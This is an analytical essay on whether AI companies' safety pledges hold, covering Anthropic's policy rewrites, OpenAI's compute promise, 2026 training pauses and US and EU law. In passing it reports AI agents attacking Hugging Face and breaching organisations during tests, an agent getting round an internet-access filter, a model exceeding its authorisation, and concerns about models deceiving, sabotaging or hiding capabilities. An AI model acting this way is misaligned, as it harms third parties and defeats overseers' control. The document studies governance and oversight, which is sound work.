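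These are serious reasons, but they don't fully explain the timing. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it believed the safeguards its thresholds required were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later it warned that some might be impossible without collective action. As an example, it cited RAND's statement about SL5, the hardest security standard. But according to Williams and Freund, the ASL-4 security standard corresponded to SL4, the level below. The old policy did warn that a higher standard than ASL-4 might be needed for models that dramatically sped up AI research, so SL5 had some relevance. Still, the fact that SL5 was out of reach doesn't show that the old policy's minimum was too.

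Nobody can tell from the decision alone whether Anthropic was more worried about safety or about its business. A company would drop the promise if it sincerely believed a pause would make the world more dangerous, but also if it didn't want to lose customers. The critics' argument doesn't depend on the motive, because people who relied on the promise lose the same protection either way.

The promise that Anthropic retained fits the critics' argument rather well, because it in effect commits the company to pause when it would lose least by doing so. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and will continue the delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. A lead makes a pause more useful, because nobody else is about to release something equally dangerous, but it also greatly reduces what Anthropic would lose by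 pausing.

### Whether it broke its word

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the new policy leaves too much to trust. His main objection, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), is to its reliance on "strong arguments" that a model is safe, which Anthropic both writes and judges. He believes a company can always convince itself if the matter is important enough to it. The old safety levels were supposed to constrain Anthropic, or at least force it to admit that it had broken its promise.

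Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic's promises about competitors cover a race it is clearly winning and one in which its rivals have strong safeguards, but not a close race against a rival with weaker safeguards. He considers this last case the most likely, and assumes that Anthropic would carry on if it happened.

Mowshowitz's claim that nothing in the policy stands between a model and its release goes slightly too far. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant deployment decisions. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers' models already pose, it also needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors. Mowshowitz welcomed this second requirement. But his larger point is right, because no finding about a model would oblige any of these people to refuse,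 except in two cases. Anthropic has promised to delay if it has a clear lead, and to at least match its rivals' safeguards if those are strong.

Other critics were angrier about the old promise than about the new policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs a non-profit in the AI safety community, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was binding. When he pressed them about whether the company was speeding up AI development, they offered the RSP as the commitment he could hold it to. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly rebuked a critic for saying that the policy left the conditions for a pause unclear. Another commenter wrote that people had chosen jobs partly because they believed Anthropic would stop if the danger became too great.

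Hubinger replied that he had only called the conditions clear, not said that the company would never change them. Karnofsky was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen of people acting on a promise they had received. But Drake Thomas, who also works at Anthropic, conceded much of the complaint. He accepted that the original text and many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this showed poor judgment. He also thought the RSP had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety.

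That concession matters more than the dispute about what the footnote allowed, because people seldom rely on a policy's exact wording when the staff who wrote it explain what it means. A reader could have worked out from the policy that Anthropic was free to change it, but the company benefited from the stronger interpretation while it lasted.

The complaint also suggests that a failed pledge may leave people worse off than if the company had never made it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had used its commitments to make the case for voluntary pledges when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. If a government held back because it expected companies to restrain themselves, it missed a chance to regulate. Thomas saw the effect differently, since the pledges were meant to show that such rules could work and so make laws more likely.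 Neither offered evidence that a particular government had changed its plans because of the RSP.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund disliked the new RSP at first but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They still think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. They don't expect the same reaction if the company publicly reports that the risk is too high and explains why it is going ahead. They also worry that other companies will loosen their own promises and ignore the additions Anthropic made to compensate.

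They were reassured partly because Anthropic lowered its promises about the future without weakening any safeguard already in place. It promised to maintain the ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It also said it would make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. Even so, Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet the commitments that remain.

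They defend the change by comparing three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much its own models added to the danger. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered more transparency instead. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about a company's limits is better than a commitment it won't follow.

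The comparison is persuasive up to a point, but those who make it concede most of what the critics claim. Williams and Freund say the loss of the pause troubled them less partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to carry it out. Anthropic's defenders and critics agree that it was unlikely to do so, but disagree about whether a pledge that nobody expects to last is useful while it is in force.

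Anthropic could also have made a less drastic change. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for its safety goals, or required its board to approve deploying any model above a certain level of capability. These promises would not have stopped the company for years, and they would have been easy enough to keep and specific enough for someone to notice if Anthropic broke them.

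### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year later. By then, according to Fortune's sources, the team had received far less than its share.

OpenAI had no need to rewrite its promise, because it had never set out how anyone would measure compliance. The promise covered four years of computing power, so no single refusal of the team's requests for chips broke it, and each could look like an ordinary decision about priorities. OpenAI could therefore miss its target without ever deciding to abandon it, whereas Anthropic had to announce its policy change and defend it in public.

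Keeping the promise would have meant using chips for safety research that could otherwise have trained or run products. But OpenAI promised only a share of the computing power it had in July 2023, so as the company bought more chips, the promised amount would have become a smaller part of the total.

This complicates the critics' argument as well as Karnofsky's. If the reporting is right, the pledge failed well before keeping it could have threatened the company's future. A pledge may fail even when keeping it would not require a large sacrifice, just because somebody else in the company wants the same resources and nobody has the authority to insist that it be kept.

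### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, both companies stopped work that was valuable to them. This counts against the view that companies never put safety before speed, but what it shows about pledges depends on why they stopped.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. It announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). A month before the announcement, it had discovered that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The order of events suggests that the attack led to the pause.

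Anthropic's pause also followed an embarrassment. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 31 August, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

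The RSP is unlikely to have caused this pause. Anthropic had removed its promise to pause six months earlier, and in April it had added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Williams and Freund also point out that version 3.0 no longer referred to cyber operations. Anthropic therefore paused without a pledge to do so, although many people had thought it would pause only because of one. The pause was far shorter than the one Anthropic had been unwilling to promise, which Karnofsky thought might last for years.

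In September OpenAI stopped work again after an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company ended that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Both reports attribute the pause to what agents had done, not to a threshold in a policy.

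OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is better evidence for pledges, because the company acted on a test before releasing the model. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to test its models, although that promise didn't cover what should happen if a model did badly.

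But the company had other reasons to hold the model back. Customers are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI could be blamed for what it did. OpenAI had also begun releasing GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, so it still had a new model to sell. The Joint Commitment cannot be credited with any of these stops, because the companies signed it on 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1.

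The pause most likely to have been caused by a pledge came earlier, on 7 August. OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI's framework is one of the eight in which METR had found conditions for halting development. Stopping some work because a model might have crossed a threshold is roughly how an if-then commitment is supposed to operate.

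OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. If the pressure that Karnofsky described always decided the matter, the company would have found a reason to say otherwise. But admitting that a model is dangerous is much easier when the company can still sell a version of it, and OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, with its most powerful hacking abilities restricted to a small group of testers.

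The August pause also came less than three weeks after OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may have stopped work because its framework set out what staff should do about a dangerous model, or because it had just seen what its models could do. It would be a clearer test if a company held back a finished model for many months because of its own threshold, before any incident and while its rivals kept selling theirs.

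## The case for putting law behind the pledges

People who hold the third view can accept much of what Karnofsky and his critics say. A pledge may well lead to useful work while it is easy to keep, and the company may well drop it when it isn't. They see a pledge as useful mainly as a draft of a law. Companies try out a practice, and a legislature then turns it into a duty that someone outside the company can enforce.

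Williams and Freund note that companies' safety frameworks have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic explained its RSP rewrite by saying it couldn't justify pausing when its rivals wouldn't. Williams and Freund argue that this reasoning should lead the company to push harder for rules that apply to all of them, and they think its efforts so far fall short of that.

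Others argue that public promises need only light legal backing, because AI changes faster than legislation and companies know more about their models than regulators do. The law already lets the government punish companies that deceive their customers, so it may be enough for companies to make their promises in public and for the government to sue those that lie.

### Treating a broken pledge as deception

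The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and it doesn't need a law about AI to do so. Under its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, it has to show that a company said or left out something likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably, and that the point was material, meaning likely to affect the customer's choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It generally presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material.

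Suppose Company A tells its customers that no more than 40 people can copy its model weights, when 130 can. The claim is explicit, specific and false, so the FTC would have a fairly simple case. If Company A had said only that it kept the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", the phrase in the 2023 commitments, the agency would first have to establish what customers took that to mean.

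Promises about the future are even harder for the FTC to enforce. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power at least included a number. But it was aimed more at researchers who might join the Superalignment team than at people who pay for ChatGPT, and a company can break a promise it meant to keep. The FTC can do even less when a company openly withdraws a promise. After February 2026, nobody who read Anthropic's new policy could reasonably think the company still promised to pause. Companies can therefore largely avoid FTC action by announcing that they are withdrawing a promise instead of quietly breaking it.

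A first offence may also cost a company little, because it usually leads to an order to stop the deception, and large fines follow only if the company violates that order. In 2011 Facebook, now Meta, settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

The FTC is now investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The news came out one day after the Joint Commitment was signed (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). But the agency had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, so the new pledge can't have prompted the investigation (The Indian Express, *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*). In October the agency demanded documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with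 some of the companies' marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Somebody building a deception case would want both, to compare what the companies did with what they told the public. When the FTC confirmed the investigation, it did not say whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

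State attorneys general went further on 14 October, when eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. The states allege that the company misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reported that the states want fines and changes to OpenAI's safety practices, and that Arkansas also wants limits on advanced testing and on self-improving models until more safeguards are in place. A court order imposing those limits would go far beyond punishing a false statement. But most of the allegations concern harm to children and vulnerable users, which consumer law commonly addresses. Pledges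 about weapons or stolen model weights protect the general public, most of whom never bought anything from the company.

### Requiring a company to follow its own framework

California took a different approach with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the statute's text in the legal database Counsel Stack. The framework must describe, among other subjects, how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the company chooses the thresholds itself.

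If the company then fails to follow its framework, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, without having to find a customer whom the company misled. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk or whether it is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

This closes some of the loopholes that the critics identified. If Company A writes the limit of 40 people into its framework, the attorney general only has to count people to check whether the company kept to it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets the company redact trade secrets and security details when it publishes, but it requires the company to explain the redactions as far as it safely can and to keep the full text for five years, so investigators can ask for it.

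SB 53 still lets a company rewrite its framework whenever it likes, provided that it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives its reasons. A company could lawfully abandon a promise to pause, as Anthropic did. The law also doesn't solve the collective action problem, because it requires each company to keep its own promises but not to match a rival's. A developer with weak protections can still set the pace for its rivals, as long as it has described those protections accurately.

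The law also didn't cover the first serious incident after it took effect, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. The gap is probably due in large part to the law's definitions. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and the other categories are narrow too. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a broader bill by Wiener the year before he signed SB 53, and even SB 53 became weaker after industry lobbying, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

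SB 53's defenders see its modesty as deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen writers, argues that lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence needed for better rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose what supports them, and officials check the claims. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI, but the report calls for more reporting of serious incidents and stronger independent assessment. In November, Newsom's administration also recommended going further, through legislation with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

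New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same general model, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, her office said the maximum penalty was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also requires independent audits to check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks.

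The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out one way to do this, which includes writing a safety framework and sending it to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show that they meet the duty in another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. It can also order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, which California's attorney general can't do under SB 53.

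### Anthropic's two documents

Such laws can lead a company to separate its legal compliance document from its voluntary policy, as Anthropic did. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements. According to its Transparency Hub, it kept the RSP as a voluntary policy setting out what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

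The legal compliance framework and the voluntary RSP cover different sets of risks. The compliance framework covers hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Williams and Freund observed that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the RSP when it rewrote the policy in February. The compliance framework still includes them.

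The compliance framework's list closely matches the risks that all signatories of the EU code, including Anthropic, must assess. Regulators most likely settled the list. If so, the law kept Anthropic formally responsible for assessing several risks that its voluntary policy had dropped or never fully included. This doesn't show that Anthropic protects anyone better against those risks, and the company also studied some of them outside both the framework and the policy.

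Anthropic treats automated AI research as one of its most serious concerns, yet it sets the threshold for this risk in its voluntary RSP rather than in the legally binding document. The only certain consequence of missing an RSP commitment is embarrassment, so a manager with too few engineers for both documents has an obvious reason to put the legal one first.

The split also limited what SB 53 could do about the promise to pause, because a company can leave its most ambitious promises out of its legal framework. The promise was still in the RSP when the law took effect, but Anthropic had already named a different document as its legal framework, so removing the promise in February changed only a voluntary policy. The ban on misleading statements might still apply if Anthropic misdescribed how it follows the RSP, since that would also be a statement about managing catastrophic risk.

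### Careful to comply, or careful to promise little

Companies can comply with a law that enforces their own frameworks either by doing more or by promising less. For example, Company A might promise that no more than 40 people will be able to copy its weights, then end the year with 60. Company B might promise only "appropriate limits" and end the year with 250. Company A would have broken the law and Company B probably wouldn't have, even though Company A's weights are much safer. Company A's lawyers would then have good reason to suggest Company B's wording for the next framework.

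OpenAI's computing pledge would have raised the same problem. If it had been part of a framework under SB 53, the attorney general could have asked for records of how OpenAI allocated its chips, and the company would have had to decide what 20% meant. That might have saved the pledge, or the company's lawyers might have removed it before publication, leaving the team with no promise to cite.

It isn't clear which effect is stronger. Anthropic loosened its voluntary promises in the same winter that SB 53 took effect, but it blamed competition and the pressure on its threshold decisions. The timing alone doesn't show that it feared being sued, and vague wording was common in frameworks before the law existed. The law has, however, made ambiguity a bigger problem for critics and officials, who now have to agree on what a sentence means before anybody can enforce it, as in the dispute over whether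 OpenAI followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

Raising the penalty helps less than one might think, because it makes a company more careful to follow its written commitments but also gives it a stronger reason to commit to less. The more direct remedy is to have someone judge whether the framework is good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that attempts this, the FRONTIER Act, in Congress in July 2026. It would require a yearly audit of whether a large developer follows its own framework. For a very large developer, a licensed outside organisation would also judge whether the framework, if followed as written, keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuse on X. Company B would then have to defend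 its "appropriate limits" to an assessor who could reject them.

The bill's penalties are also heavier, at up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A year-long violation could cost $365 million. The government would license the assessors, but the companies would still hire them, so much would depend on whether assessors were willing to risk losing a client by giving it a bad assessment.

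### Whether the Joint Commitment is enough

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the Joint Commitment can keep most of the advantages of a light, flexible approach while addressing concerns about negligent or reckless development. Companies have to show that their risk management process is sound, and an expert auditor examines the claim and may find a flaw before it hurts anyone. Each company picks its own auditor, who needs no government licence, which avoids the delays and rigidity of a licensing system. If something goes wrong, the audit record should help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. Because the promises are public, the FTC could punish a company that breaks them.

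According to Cato, the text also leaves open which agency decides whether controls are "robust", and whether a good audit protects a company from a lawsuit. The government might only impose fines, or it might use export controls to keep a company's models off the market, as Cato says it did with Anthropic's. A new developer that never signed would have no clear obligation unless courts came to treat the commitment as an industry standard, which could take years. Cato fears that these gaps give the executive branch wide power to punish AI companies with little justification.

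These questions weaken Cato's case for the voluntary approach. Cato values the commitment for its flexibility, but the same vagueness leaves companies unable to tell what the government may do to them. A legislature would normally settle these questions in a statute that names the regulator, the standard and the maximum penalty. SB 53 already settles the question about new developers, because it applies to any large enough company, whether or not it signed anything.

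The FTC's role is also less secure than Cato suggests. The commitment is 308 words long and uses "should" throughout, as the newsletter AI Central pointed out. A company that says companies should have an outside auditor has not claimed to have one, so its statement isn't plainly false if it has none. The FTC would have a stronger basis for a case once each company said in its own name what it had put in place. The agency would also have to be willing to bring one. Under its chair, Andrew Ferguson, it has been less aggressive towards business and has aligned itself with President Trump's priorities, The Indian Express noted. Trump hosted the signing of the pledge. When a reporter asked whether it bound anyone, he called it "morally binding", according to Common Dreams (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

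AI Central complained that the commitment had no enforcement mechanism, deadlines or consequences, and required less of the companies than they had publicly called for that month. The White House has since set dates, which addresses only the complaint about deadlines. The newsletter also claimed that every signatory already operated all four layers. That seems too strong, because a company that already had a suitable independent auditor would not need until the end of December to hire one. But if the claim is even roughly right, a company could keep much of this pledge without doing anything new.

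Its other objection is that the companies are writing their own rules. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify" the measures later. If Congress did so, the six companies would have designed the law and shown that they complied before it existed, while smaller rivals would have to build the same teams and committees from scratch. Cato shares some of this worry, since smaller companies were not involved. Ferguson, the official who would enforce the pledge, appears to share it too. AI Central reports that he has described the leading companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors through the cost of compliance.

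That is a good reason to be careful about who has to comply, but a weak one for leaving the pledge voluntary. The FRONTIER Act would require continuing review by a licensed assessor only for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, and amuse on X concedes that a start-up would not face this on its first day. The newsletter still warns of a shortage of assessors. If only a few organisations qualify and each review takes months, the wait could hold back a growing company as effectively as a ban. The sponsors partly anticipated this by having a government watchdog study the market for assessors every year.

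Congress may not pass any of this soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. The bill as introduced would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would also require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Anthropic's thresholds leave this subject to its voluntary policy. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump opposes legislation and prefers to let the companies police themselves.

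## Whether a pledge has an agreed meaning inside the company

A regulator or an assessor can't judge whether a company kept a pledge until somebody decides what the company promised. The company's own staff need to know even earlier, because people who interpret the pledge differently may work towards different things, and a manager can't report that the work is finished without knowing what it had to achieve.

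### Two readings of ASL-3 security

Anthropic staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 security had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. Under the stricter interpretation, it had to stop even technically skilled employees who were allowed to use the weights.

The disagreement affected which work was necessary. Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably met the less demanding standard without its limits on how fast data can leave its network, and that the more demanding standard was unrealistic in the time available. If he is right, the limits were a large project that one version of the pledge didn't require and that wasn't enough to meet the other.

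The policy's wording favoured the demanding version until May 2025, when Anthropic amended it to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic justified the change by saying that novices could do the most harm with its models if large numbers of people could use them without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. Because few employees could steal the weights, it thought they added little to the risk. With models that automate AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which can happen without anyone stealing the weights.

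These arguments are reasonable, although a single employee who leaked the weights online could also give many people a model without safeguards. Anthropic's timing is harder to defend. In October 2024 it had clarified which attackers the standard covered, and if it had given these reasons then, its security staff could have chosen their projects accordingly. Because it waited until it was about to activate ASL-3, outsiders can't tell whether the arguments or the approaching deadline led it to narrow the standard.

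### Numbers, tests, dates and people

A company can make a vague term specific with a number, a named test, a date or the judgment of a named person. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy relied heavily on numbers, tests and dates. In October 2024, the company's review found four shortfalls, including late tests and a missing safety margin. Anthropic considered the risk from all four minimal.

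A pledge is least open to dispute when it sets a number, provided someone can measure the quantity. Company A, the invented developer that promised to let no more than 40 people copy its weights, can check whether it kept the promise by counting the people with that access. By contrast, the first RSP set a sixfold "scaling buffer" as a safety margin, meant to warn Anthropic well before a larger model reached a dangerous level. Nobody could confidently predict when that would happen, so the company replaced the figure with a requirement for informal estimates.

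People who agree on a number can also disagree about what it measures. In February 2026 Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers, and in April the company specified the rate of improvement. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI development grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold growth, while doubling researchers' productivity might produce much less.

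Anthropic revised the threshold again in July. Under the revision, the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. The company admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

When a pledge names a test, staff agree on the procedure before they know the result, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. But tests go out of date, and replacing a test with a better one can break the pledge. The first RSP specified placeholder tasks for judging whether a model could work on its own. Staff replaced them with tasks that they thought better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. According to the review, the policy might have required them to amend it before making the change.

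Naming a test also doesn't settle how hard the testers must try. Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Without them, a model can seem safer than it is. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and had recorded the gaps in an internal report. OpenAI has a rule to avoid a similar error, mistaking a model's refusal for inability. It counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

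Dates are easy to check, but a team can meet a deadline with poor work. Anthropic said the three-day delay to its tests had allowed better elicitation. If so, finishing on time would have been worse for safety. Even the three-month limit between tests had turned out to be ambiguous, so Anthropic clarified how to measure the interval when it lengthened it.

A named person can decide cases that the policy's writers didn't foresee. At Anthropic, teams that disagree can get a single answer from the Responsible Scaling Officer. But the officer may have to interpret a rule while deciding whether to approve a release that depends on that interpretation. Anthropic must publish any change to the RSP's wording, but its governance rules don't require it to publish the officer's interpretations. An outsider could therefore miss a change in what the policy means in practice.

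The 2024 review could find these shortfalls because the first RSP was specific. A reviewer can easily show that a test was three days late or that a sixfold margin was missing. The revised policy required Anthropic's testers to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries, and showing that they hadn't would take a long argument. The new rule may well be better, since it is closer to the actual danger. But fewer shortfalls in a later review would be weak evidence that the company had become more careful.

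### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, a deadline tied to an event instead of a date. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic might have abandoned the promise.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the safety levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", and that the current policy didn't include them.

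Much of this dispute is about the word "define". Defining ASL-4 could mean specifying the capabilities that would trigger it, the tests that would detect them, or the safeguards that a model would then need. By May 2025 Anthropic had published the capabilities, dropped the promise about the tests, and described the safeguards only in outline. The published capabilities were enough for it to conclude that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, because that depended on what the model could do. But the outline gave the people who would have to build the safeguards little to work from. Karnofsky found the ASL-4 goals both abstract and daunting, and the missing definitions probably contributed to the loss of urgency he described.

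That March, Anthropic had formally withdrawn the promise about tests. It argued, sensibly, that dangerous capabilities don't fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But its main page of policy updates didn't explicitly mention the withdrawal, which appeared only in the policy's changelog and a marked-up copy. The spokesperson rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, citing its formal process for approving updates. That process gives some protection against careless changes, but it doesn't help people who still rely on a promise because they don't know it was withdrawn.

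### Whether selected partners count as the public

In 2026 a similar argument broke out over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too capable to release to everyone. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* explains that Anthropic gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

The RSP then in force required a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic decided to "publicly deploy" a significantly more capable model between reports, it had to publish a discussion of how that model changed its assessment of the risks. Anthropic published this discussion on 7 April, when it announced Mythos Preview. But many of its launch partners, who included Apple, Google and Microsoft, had already been using the model for several weeks.

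An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the company probably broke its policy. Anthropic had cited the risk discussion requirement in the system card when explaining how it applied the RSP to Mythos Preview, so it seems to have treated a limited release as a public deployment. It had given access to the launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. The analysis finds no principled reason why access for those other organisations would count as public deployment when the launch partners' earlier access did not. If anything, the launch partners' access seemed more worrying, because a misaligned model with access to their systems might do damage across the internet.

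A reader who doesn't work at Anthropic defended the company, arguing that a model is publicly deployed only when the general public can use it, and the public couldn't use Mythos Preview. The reader suggested that the passage in the system card might be left over from an earlier card, or from a time when Anthropic planned a general release. The writer accepted this interpretation as reasonable but pointed out that the RSP would then have rules for models used only inside Anthropic and for models open to everyone, and none for a model shared with selected outsiders. Another reader, impatient with this defence, thought Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments if it didn't want people to hold it to the stronger interpretation.

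The ordinary meaning of "public" supports Anthropic, but the company's own system card supports its critics. Anthropic was several weeks late if the critics are right, but if the defence is right, this rule didn't require it to publish anything in April and it did more than it had promised.

A separate rule covered models that Anthropic used only internally. The company had to publish a discussion within 30 days of "determining" that such a model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the discussion appeared. But the 30 days ran from the determination. The policy set no deadline for making one, so a company could take two months to decide, publish 30 days later and still be on time.

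It was also unclear from the policy whether Mythos Preview met the condition. Anthropic judged the risk from misaligned behaviour to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". The writer asked another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, which answered that there was a strong case for including Mythos Preview because "significant" described the increase in risk. The writer was less sure, since an increase might have to be large in absolute terms to be significant.

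The writer considered most of this a dispute over details, but thought a company that fails to follow a simple checklist is more likely to get harder decisions wrong. The details would also have been easy to fix. Anthropic has since reworded the rules for these discussions, but version 3.4 still doesn't define "publicly deploy" or set a deadline for the determination.

### What OpenAI's "High" level required

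OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for hacking under its safety framework. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests, which cover hacking puzzles, reliable attacks on web applications and complete attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI regarded passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for the High level. It did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the rating as a precaution.

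OpenAI's previous coding model had not been consistent enough to qualify. It scored 87% on the company's consistency test and the new one scored 90%, so a small improvement may have been enough for the new model to qualify. The cut-off in a named test will always look somewhat arbitrary, but it is useful because it gives staff a reason to act before they are certain.

The dispute was about which safeguards the rating required. OpenAI listed several, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the framework also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. It said OpenAI appeared not to have put these in place.

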